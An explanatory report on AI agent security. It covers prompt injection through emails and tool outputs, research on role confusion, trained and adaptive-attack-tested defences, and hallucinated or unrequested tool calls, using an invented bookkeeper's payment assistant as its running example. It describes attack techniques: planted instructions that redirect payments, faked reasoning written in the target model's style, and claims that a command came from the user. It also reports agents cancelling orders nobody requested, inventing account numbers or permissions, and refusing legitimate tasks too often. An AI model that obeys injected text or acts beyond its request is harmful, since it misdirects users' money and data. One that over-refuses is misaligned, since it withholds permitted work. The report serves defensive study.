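# Injected and hallucinated commands in AI agents, and how far separating permissions contains them

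## What is a command, and where does it become an action?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, which it uses over many steps to reach a goal that a person has set. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the word more broadly, as any program that can take in information and act on its own toward an outside goal, but nearly all the agents now under discussion are built around a language model. Their mistakes have consequences that a chatbot's do not. Gu and Zhu point out in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) that an agent can deploy a software release, delete a file, leak a password or spend a budget that nobody can recover.

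AI agents can go wrong in two broad ways. An attacker can plant an instruction in something the agent reads, or the model can make something up or do something nobody asked for, with no attacker involved. The usual response is to train better models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that training is not enough on its own and that software outside the model has to check actions before they happen. To judge that argument, we need to know exactly where a model's output becomes an action.

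### The agent loop

In an invented case, a bookkeeper at a small firm has an assistant that runs on a language model. It can read the firm's email, look up invoices and make payments through the firm's bank. The bank connection also lets it set up and cancel standing orders. The bookkeeper asks it to pay Alder Ltd's March invoice for £1,840. The firm has paid Alder before, so its supplier records already hold Alder's account number.

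A good deal of ordinary software sits between that request and the money leaving the account. The model takes in text and produces text, and does nothing else. The program around it, which practitioners call the harness or the scaffold, feeds it the text and acts on what comes out. The two work in a loop:

1. The harness assembles the context window, which is the text the model works from. At the start this holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the bookkeeper's request. The tool descriptions are text like the rest. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains that they go into the system message and count towards the model's input limit.
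2. The model generates a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here the first call would probably be a search for an invoice, with "Alder Ltd" and "March" as the arguments.
3. The harness parses the call, matches the name to a function in its own code and runs that function.
4. The harness adds the result to the context window. The text of the invoice now sits alongside the bookkeeper's request.
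5. The harness runs the model again on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call in it.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of each tool and, later, the result of using it, but never the code that runs it. It could generate the sentence "I have paid Alder" even if no payment took place.

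After a pass or two through the loop, the model's output for the Alder task might contain this:

```
{"name": "make_payment",
 "arguments": {"payee": "Alder Ltd", "account": "20418857", "amount": 1840.00}}
```

Nothing has happened yet. If the harness threw this text away, every bank balance would stay as it was.

### The execution boundary

The execution boundary is the point where a proposed tool call becomes a real action on files, networks, accounts or people. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) places it between "the model decided to do this" and "this happened". For the bookkeeper, it is the moment the harness passes the payment to the bank.

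Lee and Lee also call this boundary "the only place enforcement is possible". The claim holds up fairly well if "enforcement" is read strictly, although defences exist elsewhere. *Cordon* (2026) sorts existing defences into five stages: measures taken before the model plans anything, gates on tool calls, confinement during execution, checks before results go out, and recovery and audit afterwards. Before the boundary, there is only text to work on. A developer can write "never deploy without approval" into the system prompt, but as Gu and Zhu observe, that rule sits in the same context window that an attacker writes into, so it amounts to a request. Checks after the boundary can examine what the agent did, but they may come too late for an effect that nobody can reverse, as is often the case with a bank transfer to a fraudster.

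The boundary between command and action is harder to place in real systems than in the bookkeeper's office. One tool call can set off many actions. A call to run a script is a single line of text, but the script may open hundreds of files. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for guarding coding agents, therefore works at a lower level than the tool call. It intercepts each request that a running program makes to the operating system and blocks denied operations before they take effect. Sometimes the developer doesn't control the boundary. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and developers who use them usually see the calls only after they have finished. Reading data can also cross the boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the boundary at every interface through which an agent reaches protected resources, including file access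 and network traffic, so looking up the Alder invoice crosses it just as paying the invoice does.

Whoever controls the boundary can put a check there, and computer security has established terms for such checks. The policy is the set of explicit rules for which actions and data flows the system allows, for example "pay only accounts that are in the supplier records". The reference monitor is the component that compares every proposed action with the policy before the action runs. To count as a reference monitor, it must be impossible to bypass or tamper with. Least privilege is the principle that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* already listed it as a design principle for ordinary computers. The assistant in the example violates it, since paying one invoice does not require permission to cancel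 standing orders. Permission separation is the general term for any design in which the model can propose actions but something else decides whether they may happen. These designs differ considerably in what makes that decision.

When a monitor refuses a call, the harness adds the refusal to the model's context window as an error message, and the model may then propose something else. Gu and Zhu build their analysis around these retries, each of which requires another run of the model. A monitor therefore has to withstand repeated attempts, some of which may differ only slightly from the call it just refused.

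*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a prohibited action as a security violation if a monitor blocks it before execution, no matter how thoroughly an attacker has fooled the model. The paper applies the same standard whether the action arose from outside manipulation, a model error or a misaligned objective.

Alignment here means training a model to want and do what its principals intend, and a misaligned model is one that does not. The principals are the developer who set the model up and the user it works for. The argument depends little on how far a model can want anything. Alignment changes which tool calls a model is likely to propose, while a monitor decides which of the proposed calls go through, without changing the model.

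### Prompt injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a text but followed a contrary instruction inside it. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. In SQL injection, a program builds a database query by joining a visitor's input to its own command, so a visitor who types a fragment of the command language can get the database to run it.

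GPT-3 had no tools in these examples, so the worst result was a silly answer. That changed within days. A recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work and published the replies automatically, and users soon got it to tweet about overthrowing the president. The bot's execution boundary was the point where it published a reply, and apparently there were few checks there.

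So far, the attacker has written to the model directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described how an attacker can instead plant text where an application is likely to fetch it, such as on a web page, in a code repository or in an email, without ever using the application. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They also listed assistants that can both read and send email as likely targets.

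NIST's glossary defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In the direct form, the attacker is the system's own user. In the indirect form, the attacker controls an outside resource that the model takes in while it works. The indirect form matters more for agents like the bookkeeper's, because the bookkeeper has no reason to rob the firm through its own assistant, but anyone can send the assistant an email. Models are vulnerable to both forms because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text.

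### Five ways to get the Alder payment wrong

Suppose that, while searching the mailbox for the invoice, the assistant opens a message from a stranger. The message instructs AI assistants to send the money to a different company, and the model generates a payment to that company. The redirected payment is an injected command, meaning a tool call caused by an attacker's text. The injection is indirect because the bookkeeper neither typed the message nor saw it. *Trident* (2026) uses a similar case as its worked example, with a caterer in place of Alder. The call itself has no defect, since the tool and the account exist and the assistant has permission to make payments.

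The next two outcomes need no attacker. In the first, the model generates a call to a tool named "approve_invoice", which the harness doesn't have. In the second, it calls the real payment tool with Alder Ltd as the payee, but fills in an account number that appears in no email, invoice or record. Both are hallucinated commands, which are tool calls that rely on a tool, file, argument or permission that the model made up.

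The missing tool is close to harmless, because the harness has nothing to run. In OpenAI's sample code, an unknown function name raises an error. The invented account number is more dangerous, because it has the right number of digits and sits in the right field. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes tool calls conform to the declared format, but the invented number already conforms. If it belongs to somebody, that person receives £1,840. OpenAI's guide also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their program already has, which would help more here. The guide's example is a refund tool that takes no order number, because the code can supply it. Similarly, a payment tool could take the supplier's name and fetch the account number from the firm's records, so the model would have no account number to fill in.

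Or the assistant pays Alder correctly and then cancels the standing order for the firm's rent, which nobody had mentioned in the request or in any email. This is an unrequested command, a valid tool call that neither the user nor an attacker asked for. Every element of the call is genuine, so the fault shows up only when one compares the call with the task. That comparison is hard because users also leave out steps they want done. The bookkeeper did not mention searching the mailbox either, but would be annoyed if the assistant refused to do it. Least privilege would have prevented the cancellation if someone had worked out beforehand which permissions paying an invoice requires.

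In the fifth case the model makes no mistake. A fraudster has sent the firm a copy of Alder's invoice with different bank details, and the assistant finds it, reads it accurately and pays the account printed there. This fits NIST's definition of an injection poorly, because the fraud does not exploit the joining of untrusted text to a trusted prompt, though one could still call it an injection because an attacker's text determined where the money went. A model that kept instructions and data perfectly apart would still use the false account number as data, and a tired human clerk might too. The forged invoice is better treated as a separate case, in which the command is faithful to the request but based on false information.

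A monitor can go wrong here along with the model. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing rules about what agents may do, acknowledges this with a similar example, in which a compromised directory returns the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its rule to look addresses up there. Much therefore depends on where the policy gets its facts. A rule to pay the account on the invoice lets the forged invoice through, while a rule to pay the account in the supplier records blocks it, unless someone has already changed those records to match the forgery.

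Better alignment might well prevent the bookkeeper's redirected payment and cancelled rent. It helps less with the invented account number, since a well-intentioned model can still get a number wrong, and less still with a good forgery. In all these cases, a monitor at the boundary receives a proposed tool call, which it can check without establishing what caused it. But it needs a rule that distinguishes wrong calls from right ones, and true facts to apply the rule to. Can one mechanism at the boundary deal with all five cases?

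## Why do models obey instructions hidden in data, and can training stop it?

The redirected Alder payment goes wrong well before the execution boundary. The model gives a sentence in a stranger's email as much weight as one from the bookkeeper, and generates the payment the email asks for. If training could reliably prevent this, a monitor would have much less to catch. Developers made real progress in 2026, but the way models take in text makes the problem hard to fix.

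### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Before each run, software joins everything in the context window, including the stranger's email, into a single sequence of tokens. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats.

The software marks the source of each piece of text with role tags, special tokens that label it as coming from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. Many models also have a role for their chain of thought, the reasoning they generate before an answer. Attackers can't easily forge the tags. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecPO* that a well-written library stops any message from breaking out of its role, so the stranger's email cannot end the tool result and begin a user's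 message.

Even a genuine role tag is just one more token in the sequence. It changes the output only as far as training has taught the model to respond differently to the text that follows it, and no separate code enforces the distinction when the model departs from that training. An operating system, by contrast, blocks access to a protected file no matter what the requesting program contains, because separate code checks the permission.

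Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested agents with a stored memory that an attacker could write to. Leong notes that a claim of authority inside untrusted text "is itself just more tokens". Attackers may not even need to claim authority. When a memory record contained a casual request to delete files, along with a reason, all ten hosted models tested called the deletion tool. Failures were common when the system prompt contained nothing against deletion, but largely disappeared when it prohibited deletion outright.

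### Recognising roles by style

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used probes to test how much four open models rely on role tags. Probes are simple classifiers that estimate a property of a text from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes for each token). To train the probes, they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags. Because the passages were the same for every tag, the probes could learn only how each tag changed the activations.

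They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. On average, the probes gave tokens in the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. With every tag removed, the average was still 83%. It was 85% again when the whole conversation was inside user tags, which should have marked every word as the user's, because the text still sounded like reasoning.

The important case for agents is tool output that sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and wrapped the users' messages in tool tags. In all four models, the messages still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool text. Models therefore recognise roles by style as well as by tags, and rely mostly on style when the two conflict.

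The same scores predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file while it summarised a web page, the harmful command stayed the same and only the text around it varied. Attempts in which the command scored lowest as user text succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 70% for those in which it scored highest. About a quarter of the variants simply stated that the command came from the user, and these accounted for all of the top 5% of scores.

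A correlation like this could have another cause. More forceful wording, for instance, might raise both the score and the success rate. Another of their experiments, which planted fabricated reasoning in the target model's own style to justify a harmful request, makes that less likely. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time against models that otherwise complied at most 4% of the time, and absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones. When a second model rewrote the reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, so style evidently mattered much more than the quality of the argument.

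What happens inside the model is less certain, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Leong's probes identified source markers with at least 97.5% accuracy in four open models, but pushing the activations in the corresponding directions did not change whether the model mentioned the tool in any of 1,895 trials. Ye and colleagues' probes do predict success, though only in models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, which are probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

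Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist known attacks mainly because they have memorised what attacks look like. In *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) passed on their warning that defence will remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" without genuine role perception. Memorisation also affects legitimate requests, since a model that has learned to distrust requests to upload files will distrust them even when they come from its user.

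### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and SQL injection is now rare on websites, so it is natural to hope for a similar remedy. That remedy is the parameterised query. Suppose a program has to look up a supplier's account number by name. Instead of pasting the name that a visitor typed into its database command, a careful program sends the two separately:

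```
command:  SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?
value:    Alder Ltd
```

The database interprets the command before it replaces the question mark with the value, so the value cannot become part of the command. If a visitor types an instruction to delete the table, the database looks for a supplier with that name and finds none. The developer doesn't have to predict or recognise attacks.

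Five days after he proposed the term, Willison (2022) asked model providers for the same thing in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*. He wanted an interface with separate parameters for instructions and input, which the model would treat independently. Most providers later added a separate system prompt, but Willison's 2024 update to the article reports that it has not proved fully reliable, as one would expect if both parts still end up in one sequence of tokens.

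In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which explains how the two attacks differ. It observes that a database engine carries out instructions but stores or compares data. Parameterised queries enforce this distinction, which the engine already makes. A language model doesn't make it, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

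A different architecture might add the distinction, for example by attaching a source label to the internal representation of every token, and researchers are trying this. But models would still have a difficulty that databases don't. The developer of the supplier lookup decided in advance that the visitor's text could affect only one comparison of names, whereas people use a model to work out what the text of an invoice should affect, because nobody has decided that in advance. The amount printed on Alder's invoice has to end up in the payment, and some instructions in the data should be followed, such as a request that customers quote the invoice number.

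David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy instead, the established term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and sees a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection, so he recommends that designers aim to make it rarer and less damaging. The forecast about elimination leaves open how rare training can make successful attacks.

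### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Much of the work on training models to resist injected commands starts from an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks anything that comes from a tool. Ye and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues with proposing, in 2024, that models be trained to respect such a ranking. The developer builds examples in which lower-ranking text contradicts higher-ranking text, and rewards answers that follow the higher-ranking text. But if the trusted instruction always comes first in the examples, the model may learn to follow whatever comes first. Ye and colleagues review earlier research that found shortcuts based on position.

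SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, use preference training, in which a model learns to make one of two answers more likely and the other less likely. Meta-SecAlign starts with a collection of ordinary tasks, each made up of an instruction and some data to apply it to. It picks a second instruction at random from the same collection and plants it at the beginning or end of the data. The model is then trained to prefer the answer that the original model gave when the data was clean over one that carries out the planted instruction. Nobody has to write or grade answers by hand, so the method can easily produce thousands of examples. Meta-SecAlign also gives the untrusted data its own role, separate from the user's.

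Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded only 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out tasks while reading planted instructions. But the benchmark's attacks were fixed texts, not tailored to the defence.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks that adapt to the defence. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each one, the team chose the kind of adaptive attack they expected to work best, gave it ample computing power and let it improve on earlier failures. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

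Success against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ, an earlier defence based on training, failed in every case they tried. Defences of other kinds did little better:

- Two methods that highlight or repeat trusted text in the prompt went from as low as 1% to above 95%.
- Of four filters, which are separate programs that screen text for injections, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth 71%.
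- MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still makes the same tool calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how it works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers between them succeeded in every one.

These rates show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is little evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. They don't rank the defences, because the tests differed and two of the twelve defences guard against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. They also don't predict how often attacks on a small firm would succeed, since few criminals would put this much effort into attacking one bookkeeper's assistant. All twelve defences try to prevent or detect failures by the model, and none limits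 the agent's permissions.

### Training on stronger attacks

Sizhe Chen, who led the work on StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, published a new method with colleagues in October 2026. They blame Meta-SecAlign's failure on two faults in its training.

The simpler fault is that the planted instructions were too weak. SecPO uses adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it to resist the attacks that succeed. For each example, one language model proposes planted instructions, another scores how well they work against the latest version of the model in training, and the search keeps the best of 240 attempts. Training a model of 8 billion parameters this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Reusing the attacks from that run to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, took 7 hours on eight.

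The other fault is in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. It helps to define a model's lead as the margin by which it favours the good answer over the bad one:

```
lead(model, text) = log P(good answer | text) − log P(bad answer | text)

Meta-SecAlign:  loss = −log σ( β × [lead(new, injected) − lead(old, injected)] )
SecPO:          loss = −log σ( β × [lead(new, injected) − lead(old, clean)] )
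```

Here "old" is the original model and "new" is the one in training, while "injected" and "clean" refer to the text with and without the planted instruction. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. Both losses fall as the new model's lead grows, but they compare that lead with different things.

As an invented example, suppose the old model has a lead of +30 on clean text, but the planted instruction lowers it to −20. Partway through training, the new model has reached +10 on the injected text. Meta-SecAlign compares +10 with −20, a gain of 30, while SecPO compares +10 with +30, a shortfall of 20. Each example pushes the model with strength σ(−β × the difference), which is about 0.05 for Meta-SecAlign and 0.88 for SecPO. Meta-SecAlign therefore eases off once the model has improved on its own vulnerable starting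 point, whereas SecPO keeps pushing until the model behaves as if the injection were absent. SecPO also pushes hardest on the examples that fooled the old model most.

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen3.6-27B. DTaP is a benchmark of agent tasks with strong but fixed injections. Chen and colleagues used 1,838 of its 1,998 cases because they could not reproduce the other 160, which were for MacOS and Windows.

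| Test | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, utility | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attack, up to 800 attempts per task | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

The adaptive attack reproduces one from the twelve-defence test, and SecPO's training did not include it. On a separate set of instruction-following tasks, the same type of attack succeeded 93.7% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Using stronger attacks in training lowered this to 60.9%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 13.3%.

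SecPO's training examples contained no agent tasks or images, yet the model resisted injections in agent tasks and every instruction that attackers wrote into images, even after 1,600 attempts. This is hard to explain if training can only teach a model to memorise attacks. It doesn't prove that the model now tells roles apart properly, but Chen and colleagues have released both the defended and undefended versions, so anyone could test this by running Ye and colleagues' probes on them.

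The attacks that still worked tended to resemble social engineering, presenting the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also finished the user's task, which would give the user little reason to suspect anything. An attacker can also supply false information instead of instructions, as the forger of the Alder invoice did, and training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't address that.

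Chen and colleagues argue that their results weaken the common claim that nobody can rely on a model for security. That seems fair, since 8.8% after 800 attempts is much lower than 78.8%. But Meta-SecAlign also looked secure until other people attacked it, and the group expects that stronger attacks may defeat SecPO. The method also assumes that the harness labels trusted and untrusted text correctly, and the group switched off the model's chain of thought in the main experiments. SecPO also doesn't teach a model to follow an instruction in the data only when the user's request authorises it, which Chen and colleagues call an open problem. The bookkeeper would need that ability to handle the invoice that contains an instruction for customers to quote its number.

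### How far commercial models have come

Commercial models have improved too. Gray Swan, a security firm, tests models with strong injections, and its results appear in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In one test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports both figures, as well as no successful attacks in 129 scenarios for agents that use a web browser. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

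In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 depended heavily on their route. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against the version called Sol, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against the version called Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Google's model card for Gemini 3 described gains over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates, according to VentureBeat's comparison of the three companies' disclosures.

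These figures are for models from mid-2026 or earlier. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November, may do better. The companies' tests also differ too much to compare their results. Training may not be the only cause of these results, because commercial products add other protections around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against the model alone and 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

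A model can also lower its success rate by refusing more. Chen and colleagues ran Opus 5 on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose legitimate tasks require an agent to change its plans in response to what it reads. Opus 5 completed 70.0% of these tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the much smaller Qwen model with no defence. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to excessive refusals. Ye and colleagues predicted this drawback for defences based on suspicion, although a single benchmark can't establish that suspicion is the cause.

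### What a low success rate means after many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With p at 1% and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. To hold the risk over 100 attempts down to 1%, the defender would have to reduce the attacker's success rate to about 0.01% per attempt. Willison argued in 2022 that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

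Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can be wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan success rates for that model, from late 2025, of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are immune and each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of tasks, because repetition doesn't help with the immune half. Uneven vulnerability always makes the success rate lower than the formula gives, provided that the attempts on any one task are independent of each other. SecPO's remaining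 failures look uneven too. Half of the successful AgentDojo attacks needed no more than about 96 of a possible 800 attempts. If the tasks were equally resistant, the successes would have been spread fairly evenly over the whole range. However, there were only seven successes, so this is weak evidence.

The adaptive attacks in the twelve-defence test used each failure to improve the next attempt, so later attempts were more likely to succeed. A success rate measured on first attempts would therefore understate the danger. David C recommends that defenders log failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and the failures may expose them. If the bookkeeper's firm blocks a sender after one suspicious email, that sender can't make a hundred attempts.

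Blocking is less effective against an attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 firms. At a success rate of 1%, the attacker can expect about 100 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the firms use the same model with similar settings, the actual number may vary widely, because the same email may work on most of them or almost none.

How low the attack success rate must be depends on what the agent can do. Willison accepts that a defence working 95% of the time may be enough for some applications, and a tool that only summarises newsletters for its owner is probably one of them. David C advises designers of agents with tools to assume that an attacker will do the worst that direct access to those tools allows. If the bookkeeper's assistant reads 1,000 hostile emails a year and 0.1% of them succeed, the firm should expect about one redirected payment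 a year, for as much money as the payment tool allows.

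## Why do models issue invalid or unrequested commands?

Even if nobody sent the bookkeeper's firm a hostile email, its assistant could make up an account number for Alder or cancel the standing order for the rent without being asked. Training a model to ignore injected instructions does little to prevent these errors, because they can happen without any injection. Much of the cause is how developers train and grade models, and some is how much people leave out of their requests.

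### Wrong tools and made-up arguments

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) divides agents' tool errors into two types. In a tool selection hallucination, the agent picks a tool that doesn't exist or doesn't suit the task. The call to "approve_invoice" is one example, and another would be setting up a monthly standing order of £1,840 to Alder when the firm owes a single payment. In a tool calling hallucination, the agent picks a suitable tool but gets the arguments wrong, leaves some out or makes them up, as with the invented account number.

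The survey lists four causes. The tool's documentation may be incomplete or misleading. The model may have seen too few training examples of complicated tool use, such as tasks where one call has to come before another. Tools also change after training, so a model may call a function that the bank has since renamed or withdrawn. Finally, the agent may not notice that it can't do the task with the tools and information it has, and may well produce a call anyway.

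Developers can write better documentation and supply current tool descriptions. The last cause is more puzzling, because one would expect an assistant that lacks an account number to look it up or ask.

### Plausible text and missing facts

A model generates an account number token by token, like any other text, and this process doesn't itself involve looking anything up. If the assistant has just looked up Alder in the supplier records, the right digits are in the context window and are probably the most likely continuation. If it hasn't, the model still computes a probability for every possible digit and produces eight plausible ones.

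In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that one should expect such errors after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text. They assumed that the collection contained no false statements at all. They then considered a sorting task with a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the collection and half random errors. Any language model can do this sorting, by classing a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Its error rate when it generates text then obeys

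```
error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ
```

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements really occur. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

The proof deals with the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If the model classes an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above the threshold, so it will sometimes generate the error. If it classes valid statements as errors, it has given them too little probability. Probabilities have to add up to one, so when δ is small, most of the missing probability goes to errors.

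An eight-digit account number for Alder has one right value and 99,999,999 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. If the right number wasn't in the training text, a model can't distinguish it from the others, and any number it generates will almost certainly be wrong. Models make far fewer errors on facts that the training text repeats. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues found that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, but it will rarely get a capital city wrong. Similarly, an agent is more likely to get the name of one firm's invoice folder wrong than a common shell command.

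The bound applies to models straight after pretraining. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know," so OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable.

### When a guess scores better than a question

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations on grading. Most benchmarks work like an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is unsure should always guess, because a guess can't lower the score. If a wrong answer costs L points instead, and the guess is right with probability p, guessing pays only when

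```
p − L × (1 − p) > 0,   that is, when   p > L / (1 + L)
```

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The bookkeeper might consider a misdirected payment 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, and would then want the assistant to ask unless it was at least 99% sure. A developer who selects models on accuracy alone applies no penalty for wrong answers.

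The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. As a simple remedy, the group also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so they would have scored lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can learn to adjust its caution to match.

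This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of any model's guessing it explains, since developers also train models in ways that reduce hallucination. The argument applies fairly naturally to agents. If a benchmark counts only completed tasks, an assistant that stops to ask for an account number scores no better than one that fails.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that rewarding results can make agents invent tools. Its requests each needed a particular tool, 296 tools in all, but the model did not have that tool. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made up a tool or its output 34.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful outputs. After such training on tasks that required the model to reason before using tools, the rate rose to 90.2%. The model's score on a separate benchmark of real tool use also rose, from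 13.6% to 23.5%. Training on mathematics problems, with no tools involved, also increased the invention of tools.

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step, because the same training without it raised the rate only to 41.4%. But the version that reasoned also learned the training task much better, so reasoning wasn't the only difference between the two. The size of the effect also varied a lot. Qwen3-8B, a newer model with an optional reasoning mode, invented tools 4.1% of the time with the mode off and 5.4% with it on. These experiments used only small open models, so the results may not hold for leading commercial ones.

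### What a schema guarantees

A schema is the declared format of a tool call. It lists the available tools, the arguments that each one takes and the type of value that belongs in each argument. Software can enforce a schema while the model is generating, by ruling out at each step any token that would break the format. The result is a well-formed call, which is useful, since the harness can always parse it and match it to a real tool. The assistant's possible mistakes with the Alder invoice show how much this leaves open:

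| Proposed call | Fits the schema? | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| "approve_invoice" | No | The tool doesn't exist |
| Payment with no account number | No | A required argument is missing |
| Payment to an invented account | Yes | The number isn't Alder's |
| Monthly standing order to Alder | Yes | The firm owes one payment |
| Cancellation of the rent | Yes | Nobody asked for it |

A strict schema might even make a model more likely to invent values. If the payment tool requires eight digits, a model that has started to generate a payment can't enter "unknown" and has to fill in eight digits, even if it hasn't been given the right ones. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the assistant a tool for asking the bookkeeper, but the model still has to choose to use it.

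Mistakes that fit the schema are common. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) found at least one hallucinated call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by a coding agent. Only 12.7% of the hallucinated calls broke a tool's schema, and most of the others referred to files, modules or functions that didn't exist.

### Invented permissions in HALLPERM

A model can also make up a permission. For example, the bank's payment function might accept an argument called "skip_approval" that isn't in the description the model receives. If the model guesses the name and adds it to a call, a server that doesn't validate arguments properly might accept it. *HALLPERM*, a benchmark that Alam, Ahad and colleagues presented in 2026, measures how often models do this.

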